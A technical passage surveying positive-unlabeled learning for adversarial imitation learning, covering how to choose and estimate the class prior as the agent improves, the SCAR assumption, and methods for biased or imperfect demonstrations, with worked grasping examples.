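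In language-model training, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a case where the negative label is harmless by design. Its discriminator learns to tell human answers, labeled 1, from a model's answers, labeled 0, and trains only on model answers that have passed an automatic check. These accepted answers can be labeled as negatives because the check tests for correctness, so the discriminator only has to measure how closely an answer resembles human writing.

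Other recent papers use PU ideas without testing Xu and Denil's change. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) treats a small language model's answers as unlabeled and a larger model's answer as the positive example. The small model then scores its own answers, so there is no separate reward model. *PN-GAIL* changes how the discriminator uses imperfect demonstrations, as Wang and colleagues did earlier. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the non-negative estimator to recorded data.

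*Dexora* (2026) also works with recorded data, using a discriminator to weight robot demonstrations by quality. It calls the discriminator's loss positive-unlabeled, but the printed formula has no subtraction. The formula weights the positives by 0.5 and treats every unlabeled example as negative, so the loss is an ordinary PN loss with unequal weights.

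## Choosing the class prior while the agent keeps changing

The PU loss needs a value for $\eta$, the share of the unlabeled data that is good. Wang and colleagues call choosing this value an intrinsic issue of PU learning, even for fixed datasets. In imitation learning, the unlabeled data come from an agent that improves during training, so $\eta$ changes too. Xu and Denil kept it constant and left a better method to future work.

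### The replay buffer lags behind the policy

The discriminator draws its batches from the replay buffer, so the correct $\eta$ for the loss is the share of good states in the buffer, which includes the attempts of older and worse policies. Suppose the share of good behavior rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 10 million steps and then stays at 1. The correct $\eta$ depends on how much the buffer keeps:

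| Buffer keeps | At 5 million steps | At 10 million | At 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current policy's data | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The last 0.3 million steps | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The last 3 million steps | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Everything | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Someone who watched the latest rollouts at 10 million steps would see only successes and might set $\eta$ to 1. For a buffer that keeps all rollouts, the correct value is 0.5.

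Orsini and colleagues tried discriminator buffers of 0.3, 1 and 3 million transitions, and the largest worked best. They pooled the PU loss with all the other regularizers, so we can learn little about the lag itself from this result. But a large buffer does make $\eta$ change more slowly, which should make a constant value less harmful.

### A constant prior in the grasping example

In the earlier example with three kinds of state (a grasp from above, a grasp from the side and a miss), either grasp always scored 1 with the correct $\eta$. Now let the loss use a constant $\hat\eta$ instead. The ideal score becomes $\min(1,\ \hat\eta\,p_E/p_A)$, which gives these scores for a grasp:

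| Stage | Correct $\eta$ | $\hat\eta = 0.25$ | $\hat\eta = 0.5$ | $\hat\eta = 0.7$ | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Later | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| End | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With $\hat\eta = 0.5$, the score starts to fall when the agent's share of successes passes $\hat\eta$. It drops from 1 to 0.63 and then to 0.50, GAIL's final value. Grasps still rank above misses, but the reward for the same grasp keeps shrinking, as in GAIL. With $\hat\eta = 0.25$, the agent's final reward is 0.29, lower than the 0.69 GAIL would give it.

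More generally, let $q(s)$ be the true probability that a visit to state $s$ is part of good behavior. If the demonstrations are representative, the ideal score with an assumed prior is

$$D^*(s) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\hat\eta}{\eta}\,q(s)\right).$$

A wrong prior multiplies every score below the cap by the same factor. If $\hat\eta$ is less than half of $\eta$, even a certain success scores below 0.5 and counts as a failure. Du Plessis and colleagues found the same limit, half the true prior, for classification. Since $\eta$ can't exceed 1, 0.5 is the smallest constant $\hat\eta$ that avoids this error throughout training.

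Overestimating the prior instead makes scores too high. With $\hat\eta = 0.5$ and a true value of 0.2, the factor is 2.5, so any state with $q(s)$ of at least 0.4 scores 1. A loose grip that belongs to a failed attempt 60 percent of the time would get the same score as a secure lift.

### The lifting ablation and the values in use

Xu and Denil varied $\eta$ on the lifting task and, after the policy converged, measured the discriminator's average output on held-out demonstrations and a fixed set of failures. The discriminator tended to classify everything as a failure when $\eta$ was low, and classified everything as a success when $\eta$ was high. At $\eta = 0.5$, it classified both sets correctly and the policy performed best.

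The formula above explains the result for low values. The result for high values probably comes from the non-negative limit, because an ideal discriminator would still give 0 to any state the expert never visits. Suppose half of the buffer is good and $\eta$ is 0.9. Training takes reversed steps until the buffer's average reward reaches 0.9 times the demonstrations' average. If the good half scores like the demonstrations, it contributes only 0.5 times that average, so the failures need high scores as well.

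The ablation also suggests a way to choose $\eta$ without the true reward. On this task, the value that separated held-out demonstrations from known failures also produced the best policy, and collecting a set of failures is usually easy. But nobody seems to have checked this on other tasks, and Xu and Denil note that the best $\eta$ depends on the task and the number of demonstrations.

| Study | Task | $\eta$ |
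|---|---|---|
| Xu and Denil | Walking | 0.25 |
| Xu and Denil | Lifting | 0.5 |
| Xu and Denil | Stacking | 0.7 |
| Orsini and colleagues | Most of ten tasks | 0.7 |

These numbers are implausible as estimates of how often the agent behaved well. $\eta$ is lowest for walking, the easiest task, and highest for stacking, where even the best agents fell short of the expert. In practice, $\eta$ seems to control the strength of regularization. Kiryo and colleagues had also found that values somewhat above the true prior often worked best. Orsini and colleagues tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 and preferred 0.7, so a higher value might have done better.

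### When data can determine the prior

Tuning requires many training runs, so estimating $\eta$ from the demonstrations and the buffer would be useful, but this is impossible without further assumptions, even with unlimited data.

Suppose good behavior is half "banana on the tray" and half "banana in the air", failures never leave the tray, and 40 percent of the buffer is good. The buffer is then 80 percent tray and 20 percent air. But the same buffer is consistent with $\eta = 0.2$ and failures that have the banana in the air 12.5 percent of the time. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the general argument: moving some of the positives into the negative class produces a new negative distribution and a smaller $\eta$, but exactly the same unlabeled data.

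The data do set an upper limit. With $\eta = 0.5$, good behavior alone would put the banana in the air in 25 percent of the buffer, which is more than the buffer contains. The largest possible value is the smallest ratio between the two distributions,

$$\eta_{\max} = \min_s \frac{p_U(s)}{p_P(s)} = \eta + (1 - \eta)\,\min_s \frac{p_N(s)}{p_P(s)},$$

where the minimum covers states that occur among the positives. Here it is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, the true value. The limit equals $\eta$ only if the last term is zero, which is the condition called *irreducibility*. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) notes that several estimators rely on it. A stronger and more intuitive version is the *anchor set* condition, which requires some region that positives visit and negatives never do. In the example, that region is "banana in the air".

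If failed attempts sometimes lift the banana and then drop it, the region is no longer pure. If the banana is in the air a quarter of the time in failures, the upper limit becomes $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, and we could not determine from any amount of data that the true share is 40 percent.

Imitation also creates the opposite problem, because the formula assumes that the agent's good behavior has the same distribution as the expert's. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time but always grasps from above never uses one of the expert's two grasps. The smallest ratio is then 0, and so is $\eta_{\max}$. The same would happen in Xu and Denil's test with differently shaped blocks, where no rollout looks exactly like any demonstration. An accurate estimator would return 0, but a PU loss with $\eta = 0$ treats every rollout as a failure, which works less well than Xu and Denil's incorrect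 constant did.

### Estimators for fixed data, tested against the loop

The oldest of the common estimators, due to Elkan and Noto, uses a classifier that separates labeled from unlabeled examples. GAIL's discriminator is such a classifier. At a state that only good behavior visits, $p_A = \eta\,p_E$, so the ideal output is $1/(1 + \eta)$. No state scores higher, which means that the highest output $h$ on the demonstrations gives the prior:

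$$\eta = \frac{1 - h}{h}.$$

The GAIL scores in the grasping example (0.83, 0.56 and 0.50) correctly give 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

In real training, this estimator fails whenever GAIL's discriminator does. A discriminator that has memorized the demonstrations and gives them 0.99 implies $\eta = 0.01$, however good the agent is. Using held-out demonstrations doesn't solve this, since Żołna and colleagues' discriminator scored them below 0.5, which would imply that more than 100 percent of the buffer is good. The estimator also takes a maximum, so it depends on a single, possibly noisy output. Averaging over the demonstrations reduces the noise, but the average is correct only if good and bad behavior never share a state. In the tray example it gives 0.82 instead of 0.4, because every run, good or bad, includes the banana on the tray.

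*Distribution matching* needs no such classifier. It scales the positive distribution by a candidate $\pi$ and chooses the value that brings it closest to the unlabeled distribution. *Convex Formulation of Multiple Instance Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Bags* (2017) describes du Plessis and Sugiyama's version, which minimizes the Pearson divergence

$$\frac{1}{2}\int \left(\frac{\pi\,p_P(s)}{p_U(s)} - 1\right)^2 p_U(s)\,ds.$$

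Setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi = 1 / \int \frac{p_P(s)^2}{p_U(s)}\,ds$. For the tray example, this is $1/(0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2) = 0.64$, again well above 0.4, because the scaled positive density also fits some of the failures on the tray. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016) showed that this overestimation is systematic for a family of divergences, and a later version adds a penalty to correct it. In an imitation loop, overlap between the two classes is unavoidable because failed and successful episodes start the same way. The overestimate should be largest early in training, when most of the buffer is failures.

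In *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016) estimate $\eta_{\max}$ more directly. They subtract a candidate share of positives from the unlabeled data and check whether the remainder could still be a distribution. In the tray example, subtracting a share of 0.4 leaves only failures on the tray, while subtracting 0.5 leaves a negative amount of "banana in the air", so 0.5 is too large. With real samples, they represent each distribution by its average in a space of kernel features, which measure similarity between examples, and calculate the distance from the remainder to the nearest valid distribution. The estimate is the share at which this distance starts to rise from zero. Under a condition similar to the anchor set, the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

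Each candidate requires solving an optimization problem that involves every pair of examples, so a buffer with millions of states would need heavy subsampling. The similarity measure is also a problem for camera images, because a change in lighting can alter more pixels than lifting a banana does. Garg and colleagues report that the method does worse on high-dimensional data and scales poorly.

*Best Bin Estimation* reduces each example to a classifier score. For a threshold $c$, it divides the share of unlabeled examples that score above $c$ by the share of held-out positives that do. If 20 percent of the buffer and 50 percent of the held-out demonstrations score above the threshold, the estimated share of positives in the buffer is 0.4. This is correct if no failure scores that high. A higher threshold makes failures above it less likely but leaves fewer examples to count, so the method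 picks the threshold whose estimate has the lowest upper confidence bound.

The bound shows how much the number of demonstrations matters. With an unlimited buffer and 50 independent held-out examples, half of them above the threshold, the error is at most about 0.17 at 95 percent confidence. If only a tenth are above it, the limit rises to 0.84, which is too large to be useful. Since frames from the same demonstration aren't independent, a set of 50 demonstrations leaves few independent examples to hold out.

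Garg and colleagues alternate this estimate with a training step that ranks the unlabeled examples, discards the estimated share of likely positives and treats the rest as negatives. This resembles the filter that Bahdanau and colleagues used on their agent's states, except that Garg and colleagues estimate the share from the data instead of tuning it. On image and text datasets, alternating improved both the classifier and the estimate. Under ordinary training against the unlabeled data, however, the group of highest-scoring examples became less pure over time, which is worrying for long imitation runs.

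Estimating $\eta$ is harder in a reward loop than on a fixed dataset because the agent learns to raise the discriminator's output. If the agent finds a failure that scores highly, such as a gripper that only appears to hold the banana, it will repeat that failure. The high-scoring group then fills with failures, and the estimate of $\eta$ rises. A higher $\eta$ raises the discriminator's scores, which rewards the same failure even more. The opposite spiral is also possible. A discriminator that relies on lighting can produce a low estimate, which then pushes all rollout scores down. Neither spiral has been documented, but both are worth monitoring when an estimator runs inside the loop.

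### Schedules, running estimates and human labels

In their preprint, Xu and Denil suggest two replacements for the constant: a carefully chosen schedule, or a running estimate.

A schedule is simple, but it requires knowing how fast the agent will learn. If $\hat\eta$ rises to 0.7 while the agent stays at 20 percent good behavior, the factor in the score formula is 3.5, and every state with $q(s)$ above 0.29 scores 1. In Guo and colleagues' image experiments, a rapidly rising $\hat\eta$ also did worse on average than a constant one.

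A running estimate of the class prior would follow the agent's actual progress. *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior* (2018) proposes an algorithm that updates the classifier and the prior in turn, and the algorithm worked better when it started near the true prior. That suits a training loop, where the last estimate is usually a good starting point for the next. The method would still need the identifiability condition, and an early error could persist. Limiting how far $\eta$ can move in one update would at least make errors compound more slowly.

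Human labels avoid the identifiability problem. If a person watches 50 rollouts drawn at random from the buffer and finds 20 successes, the estimated prior is 0.4, with a 95 percent margin of about 0.14. With 200 rollouts, the margin is 0.07. Unlike the automatic estimates, this one doesn't depend on how the discriminator behaves or on whether the agent grasps the way the expert does. Repeating the labeling every few million steps would take a few hours of work for short episodes. Counting whole rollouts only approximates the prior, because a failed rollout can contain good states.

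The rollouts marked as failures can also enter the loss. Xu and Denil's preprint proposes the risk

$$R = R_1(U) + R_0(U) - \eta R_0(P) - (1 - \eta) R_1(N).$$

This formula makes less use of the unlabeled data than it appears to. With a symmetric loss, the first two terms always sum to 1, leaving the ordinary PN risk. With cross-entropy, this sum is smallest when $D = 1/2$ on every rollout, so the rollouts only discourage confident scores. Sakai and colleagues' weighted combination seems a better starting point because it keeps the subtraction that extracts information from unlabeled data.

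### Methods built for a shifting prior

Statisticians have studied PU learning under *prior shift*, where the share of positives differs between the training data and the data to classify. In the standard version, the distribution of examples within each class stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change.

If the new prior is known, a classifier can be corrected by moving its threshold. Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2018), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error*, showed that PU learning under a shift in class prior is equivalent to PU learning in which false positives and false negatives are weighted differently. Moving the threshold isn't enough for an imitation reward, because the reward uses the score itself.

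Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, learn a ratio between the positive and unlabeled distributions and use the prior only when classifying. A similar approach would be easy to try in imitation, because GAIL's ideal discriminator already provides the ratio, $D/(1 - D) = p_E/p_A$. Multiplying it by the current $\eta$ and capping the result at 1 gives the ideal PU score, with no need to retrain when $\eta$ changes. But the ratio must still be re-estimated as the agent changes, and without $\eta$ in the training loss, nothing stops the discriminator from separating expert and agent data perfectly.

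Estimating the new prior is harder. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) estimates it from positives, an old unlabeled set whose prior $\pi$ is known or estimated, and a new unlabeled set. Its method, TCPU, also represents each set by its average kernel features. The distance between the unlabeled and positive averages is proportional to the share of negatives in the unlabeled set, so if the distance falls to a quarter of its old value, the share of negatives has too.

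The early and later stages of the grasping example fit this exactly. With one feature per kind of state, the agent's early data differ from the expert's by $(-0.4, -0.4, 0.8)$ and its later data by $(-0.1, -0.1, 0.2)$. The share of failures therefore fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and the new prior is 0.8. Mielniczuk and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value and derived an error bound that users can calculate from their own data. On 11 datasets, including three image datasets, TCPU matched or outperformed the two methods they compared it with.

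The straight line depends on the agent's failures staying the same, but they change as the agent does. Suppose the later agent no longer misses the banana but drops it 20 percent of the time. The estimate is then 0.93 instead of 0.8, because the method's data included no failures of this kind. An agent that *always* dropped the banana would get an estimate of 0.67, although none of its behavior is good. A kernel that treats drops and misses as similar would reduce the error. Refreshing the old unlabeled set often would also help, but it would require finding the set's prior again each time.

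*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) allows the positives to change in any way but requires the negatives to stay fixed, and it assumes both priors are known. The method could help when an agent succeeds differently from the expert, but not when its mistakes change.

None of these four papers trains an agent, and it is unclear whether anyone has used a prior-shift method in a reward-learning loop. Recent work that comes close avoids a changing prior through its choice of unlabeled data. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, train models to write radiology reports from pairs of edited answers, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it. Radiologists often leave findings out, so training treats a missing mention as unlabeled instead of negative, with a separate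 prior for each type of finding. In a sample of 32 X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, 14 of the original reports did not mention it.

That prior is the share of X-rays that show the finding, and it does not change as the model learns to write, so Kobayashi and colleagues can estimate it once, before training.

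## Two assumptions about demonstrations: that they are representative and that they are good

Even with the correct prior, a model trained with the PU loss can score good behavior as bad. The loss uses demonstrations in place of the agent's own good behavior, so they must all be good and have the same distribution as that behavior. Real demonstrations often meet neither condition.

### What SCAR requires of an expert

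SCAR began as a statement about labeling. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) define the *propensity score* of an example as the probability that it gets a label if it is positive:

$$e(x) = \Pr(\text{labeled} \mid \text{positive}, x).$$

Under SCAR, $e(x)$ is the same for every positive example and equals the label frequency $f$. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use an equivalent condition, that the labeled examples have the same distribution as all the positives. This version also makes sense in imitation, where nobody labels rollouts. With $p_A^+$ for the distribution of the agent's good states, it becomes

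$$p_E(s) = p_A^+(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The expert must therefore visit the acceptable states in the same proportions as the agent does. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) makes the same assumption for learning a safety constraint, that the expert and the policy should behave alike outside the forbidden regions.

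Demonstrations rarely meet this condition. An expert takes the best route to the banana, while an agent in training often succeeds by a detour. Experts have habits, such as a preferred grasp, and an operator may start each recording from a convenient position. Experts also avoid mistakes that an agent makes and then corrects. If the agent nudges the banana against the edge of the tray and still lifts it, the nudge did no harm, but no demonstration contains that state, so its ideal PU score is 0 whatever the value of $\eta$.

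Other kinds of PU data have similar biases. Bekker and colleagues note that a patient's income and symptom severity affect whether a medical record contains a diagnosis. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the example of customer data, where very active users are more likely to have a label. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* describes a bias against positives that resemble negatives. A careful expert's demonstrations can have this bias too, because they seldom include a grip that barely holds, even though it counts as a success.

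### A biased expert in numbers

In the example with two grasps and a miss, suppose the expert now grasps from above 80 percent of the time and from the side 20 percent. The agent uses each grasp 40 percent of the time and misses the other 20 percent. Both grasps always succeed, so the correct prior is 0.8.

| State | Expert | Agent | GAIL score | PU score, $\eta = 0.8$ | PU score, $\eta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
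| Grasp from above | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Grasp from the side | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Miss | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The side grasp scores $0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.4$, which counts as a failure. No choice of prior can correct this, since even $\eta = 1$ would raise the score only to 0.5. The side grasp still gets a higher reward than a miss, so the agent can learn to grasp, but the reward favors the expert's usual grasp. If the banana lies where only a side grasp can reach it, the agent gets a low reward for the only correct action.

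The last column uses a prior estimated from the data. The estimators of the previous section compute the smallest ratio of the agent's distribution to the expert's, which here is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The expert's bias therefore lowers the estimate of $\eta$, which lowers the side grasp's score further.

The ideal scores leave out the non-negative limit, which can help here. The next table compares two classifiers by their estimated errors per 100 rollout states, with a loss of 1 per error and no slack. At $\eta = 0.5$ the limit has no effect, so both estimators give the same values.

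| States accepted | True errors | Unbiased, $\eta = 0.8$ | Non-negative, $\eta = 0.8$ | Either estimator, $\eta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grasps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Only the grasp from above | 40 | −8 | 16 | 10 |

With the correct prior, the unbiased estimator ranks the classifier that rejects every side grasp first, because that classifier's estimated error is below zero. The non-negative estimator removes the advantage of this impossible value and ranks the perfect classifier first. With the underestimated prior, both estimators rank the wrong classifier first.

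An experiment in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) fits this calculation. It used pictures of clothing, with three equally common categories as the positive class, and drew 3,000 labeled positives unevenly from the three. The non-negative estimator did poorly, mostly because this bias made the class prior hard to estimate. It was robust to the bias when given the true prior.

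Imitation is a less favorable setting than this experiment because the reward depends on the score itself. With cross-entropy, the reversed steps raise the side grasp's score, but they also raise the scores of misses.

### "Without any additional assumptions"

In the abstract of their preprint, Xu and Denil write that their approach improves GAIL "without any additional assumptions." The method uses the same demonstrations and rollouts as GAIL, but it does add statistical assumptions. In their background section, Xu and Denil draw the labeled positives from the distribution of the positive class and the unlabeled data from the whole population, which is the two-sample form of SCAR. The method also needs a value for $\eta$.

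GAIL needs neither assumption, because it isn't meant to identify which states are good. If the expert prefers one grasp, GAIL trains the agent to favor it too, as intended. Xu and Denil want the discriminator to separate success from failure, so for them the low score of a successful side grasp is an error.

nn-PUGAIL can work even when SCAR fails. In a test with blocks of a different shape, SCAR did not hold for any state, yet nn-PUGAIL outperformed GAIL. This suggests that the loss can be useful as a regularizer even if its output is not the probability of success, which is a weaker claim than the conclusion of the PU derivation.

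### Testing the assumption

Teisseyre and colleagues developed what they believe is the first statistical test of SCAR. It compares the labeled examples with an estimate of the full set of positives:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled examples.
2. Rank the unlabeled examples by its output, and add enough of the highest-ranked ones to the labeled set to match the known number of positives.
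3. Measure how far the distribution of the labeled examples is from that of this enlarged set.
4. Assign artificial labels at random within the enlarged set, measure the same distance, and repeat 300 times.
5. Reject SCAR if fewer than 5 percent of the random labelings give a distance at least as large as the real one.

The best distance was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distributions one feature at a time. It kept the false alarm rate within 5 percent on all seven real datasets, but its ability to detect violations varied much more. When the chance of a label depended on one feature, the test always detected this on a banknote dataset. On CIFAR-10 images, it did so in 41 percent of runs for a moderate dependence and 57 percent for a strong one. For image data, failing to detect a violation is therefore weak evidence for SCAR.

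Step 2 requires the class prior, and overestimating it often causes false alarms because negatives enter the enlarged set. An imitation loop would need a new prior as the agent improves. With human labels, a direct comparison is simpler. For example, if 25 of 50 successful rollouts contain side grasps and 10 of 50 demonstrations do, the difference is more than three standard errors. However, this comparison reveals the difference only if someone thinks to compare grasp types.

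Methods that do not assume SCAR can be less accurate and slower to train when the assumption is true. Teisseyre and colleagues compared a simple SCAR method with a more general one on data that satisfied SCAR. The SCAR method was more accurate on four of seven datasets and tied on another. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 81.0 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for the general method. The general method took 3 to 14 times as long to train.

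### Labeling that depends on features

In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) proposed a weaker assumption, *selected at random* (SAR), under which the propensity score $e(x)$ may depend on an example's features. With Robberechts, they showed how to correct the risk when $e(x)$ is known. A labeled example with $e(x) = 0.25$ represents four positives, three of which are probably in the unlabeled set. The corrected risk, which is right on average, counts the example four times as a positive and subtracts it three times as a negative to cancel the three unlabeled positives that the loss counts as negatives.

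In imitation, the corresponding weight for a demonstration state is $p_A^+(s)/p_E(s)$. Half of the agent's successful grasps are from above and half are from the side, so the weights are $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. With these weights, both grasps score 1. But computing them requires knowing which of the agent's grasps succeed, which is what the discriminator is supposed to learn. Weighting the demonstrations also can't correct the scores of good states that the expert never visits.

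Usually $e(x)$ is unknown, and learning it requires a restriction. Without one, a missing label could mean either that similar positives are rarely labeled or that the example is negative. Bekker and colleagues assume that $e(x)$ depends on only some of the features. If these features have few combinations of values, we can divide the data into groups in which SCAR holds, and standard methods work within each group under their usual assumptions for finding the prior.

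Separate comparisons correct for some biases in demonstrations better than others. If the operator usually placed the banana on the left of the tray, separate comparisons for left and right starts would correct for that. A preference for one grasp is harder to correct for, because the type of grasp may also affect whether the attempt succeeds.

For continuous features or many combinations, Bekker and colleagues train a classifier and a propensity model in turn. If the classifier gives an example a probability $q$ of being positive, then the probability after learning that it has no label is

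$$\frac{q(1 - e)}{1 - qe}.$$

With $q = 0.5$, this is 0.17 when $e = 0.8$ but 0.44 when $e = 0.2$. A missing label is weaker evidence that an example is negative when positives like it are rarely labeled. On eight datasets with propensity scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the method significantly outperformed two SCAR methods. In these tests, it was told which features affected the labeling, which someone using old demonstrations may not know.

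### Labeling that preserves order, and separable classes

In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019) assume only that examples more likely to be positive are also more likely to be labeled. Their method learns a score that ranks examples correctly, and a suitable threshold turns that score into a classifier.

In the grasping example, GAIL's discriminator ranks the grasp from above first, the side grasp second and the miss last. Accepting the top 80 percent of the agent's states therefore accepts both grasps and rejects the misses, even though the side grasp scores only 0.33. Giving the agent a reward of 1 for accepted states and 0 for the rest would remove the expert's bias from the reward. This still requires the correct $\eta$, and the threshold must change as the agent improves.

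The example doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption, because the expert shows one of two equally reliable grasps more often than the other. The ranking is still useful because every good state ranks above every bad one. It would fail if the expert often showed a risky grasp and almost never a safe one. This type of bias may also be fairly mild. In a test on handwritten digits, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* found that selecting positives this way shifted their distribution only slightly.

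*Separability* instead assumes that no state is good in one rollout and bad in another. The expert's proportions then don't matter. In the example, the earlier rule for error-free classifiers (accept every demonstrated state and as few others as possible) accepts both grasps without using $\eta$. But the demonstrations must cover every kind of good state, and the rule accepts any failure that is demonstrated even once. Separability is also false for many task rewards. For instance, the banana starts on the tray in both good and bad runs. The assumption is more plausible for safety constraints, where a state is either allowed or forbidden.

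*A proposal for PU classification under Non-SCAR using clustering and logistic model* (2026) and *PU classification under Non-SCAR* both combine clustering with a logistic model to classify PU data without assuming SCAR. Both address fixed datasets, whereas in imitation learning the unlabeled positives include the agent's successes, which change during training.

### When some demonstrations are bad

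Failures among the demonstrations do more damage than a biased expert. Suppose 30 percent of the demonstration states are misses, the rest are divided equally between the two grasps, and the agent behaves as before. With $\eta = 0.8$, a grasp scores $0.8 \times 0.35/0.4 = 0.7$. A miss scores $0.8 \times 0.3/0.2 = 1.2$, which the cap reduces to 1. The discriminator now scores misses higher than grasps because misses are more common in the demonstrations than in the rollouts. GAIL has the same problem, with scores of 0.47 for a grasp and 0.60 for a miss.

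The 2023 method by Wang and colleagues, called UID after "unlabeled imperfect demonstrations", avoids this by treating the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture and the rollouts as the class with known labels. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the demonstrations that resembles the agent's current behavior. The discriminator minimizes

$$L_{UID}(D) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p_A}[-\log(1 - D)] + \max\Bigl(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{p_E}[-\log D] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p_A}[-\log D]\Bigr).$$

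The subtraction removes the agent-like part of the demonstrations, so the agent learns from the remainder. Deriving the optimum state by state, as for the other losses, gives

$$D^*(s) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \lambda\,\frac{p_A(s)}{p_E(s)}\right).$$

When the agent matches the demonstrations, this equals $1 - \lambda$. Wang and colleagues give $\lambda$ instead, apparently because their formula has the two weights reversed.

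The method works only if the agent resembles the poor demonstrations at first. In a hypothetical example, half the demonstrations are lifts, half are drops, and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Agent: lifts / drops | GAIL: lift / drop | UID: lift / drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.83 / 0.36 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.36 / 0.83 | 0.10 / 0.90 |

Early in training, UID separates lifts from drops more sharply than GAIL. Once the agent lifts as often as the demonstrations do, both methods stop favoring lifts, and beyond that point both favor drops, UID more strongly. Wang and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only when the agent matches the whole set of demonstrations, good and bad. They call this self-paced learning, in which the agent learns from the best demonstrations first and gradually covers the rest. Covering the rest is undesirable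 if they are bad, so UID's benefit should come from the early and middle stages of training.

Their measurements agree with this account. UID's discriminator distinguished good demonstrations from poor ones, while GAIL's accepted both. During training, UID's discriminator accepted fewer of the good demonstrations.

In the main experiments, three simulated bodies learned to run from demonstrations by one good policy and three worse ones, in equal amounts. The worse policies were either earlier versions of a policy in training or copies of the good policy with noise added to their actions. UID's average return was 20 to 52 percent higher than GAIL's in the six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in four. The PU version of GAIL, which treats demonstrations as positives, performed about as well as ordinary GAIL or slightly worse. Wang and colleagues argue that treating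 rollouts as unlabeled may stabilize training but cannot raise the limit that poor demonstrations set on performance.

UID also did best of five methods on a task in which a robot arm fits a nut onto a peg, where only three of the ten human demonstrations were good. Wang and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter, and 0.7 usually worked best.

### Asking people to score the demonstrations

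In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) use a small amount of human judgment instead. A basketball fan can often recognize good play without being able to produce it, and even professional teams lose the ball about 14 times a game. Each scored state-action pair $x$ gets a *confidence* $r(x)$, the probability that it came from the good policy. If $\eta_E$ is the share of the demonstrations that is good, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of good behavior as

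$$p_{good}(x) = \frac{r(x)\,p_E(x)}{\eta_E}.$$

Weighting each demonstration by $r(x)/\eta_E$ therefore makes a mixed set of demonstrations equivalent to a set of only good ones. The average confidence is an estimate of the prior $\eta_E$, so we don't need to assume a value for it separately.

The first of their two methods, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then runs GAIL with the weights. With $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for the losses for targets 1 and 0, and $b$ for the share of pairs without a score, the classifier minimizes

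$$\mathbb{E}_{scored}\bigl[r\,\ell_1 + (1 - r - b)\,\ell_0\bigr] + b\,\mathbb{E}_{unscored}[\ell_0].$$

The terms with $b$ cancel on average because both sets come from the same demonstrations, but including them lets the unscored pairs reduce the variance. Wu and colleagues limited overfitting with a technique from Kiryo and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' second method, IC-GAIL, does not use the classifier. It learned more slowly than the first but performed better.

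*PN-GAIL* (2025) objects that 2IWIL overvalues common mistakes. Suppose an action with confidence 0.2 is five times as common in the demonstrations as an alternative with confidence 0.8. Its total weight is $5 \times 0.2 = 1.0$, against 0.8 for the better action. PN-GAIL instead treats a demonstration with confidence $r$ as a positive with weight $r$ and a negative with weight $1 - r$. In the convention where a high $D$ means good, its ideal discriminator is

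$$D^*(x) = r(x)\,\frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x) + p_A(x)},$$

the GAIL score times the confidence. The reward can never exceed $-\log(1 - r)$, however common the action is. If the agent chooses the two actions equally often, the ideal rewards are:

| Method | Common action, $r = 0.2$ | Rare action, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 2IWIL | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PN-GAIL | 0.13 | 0.22 |

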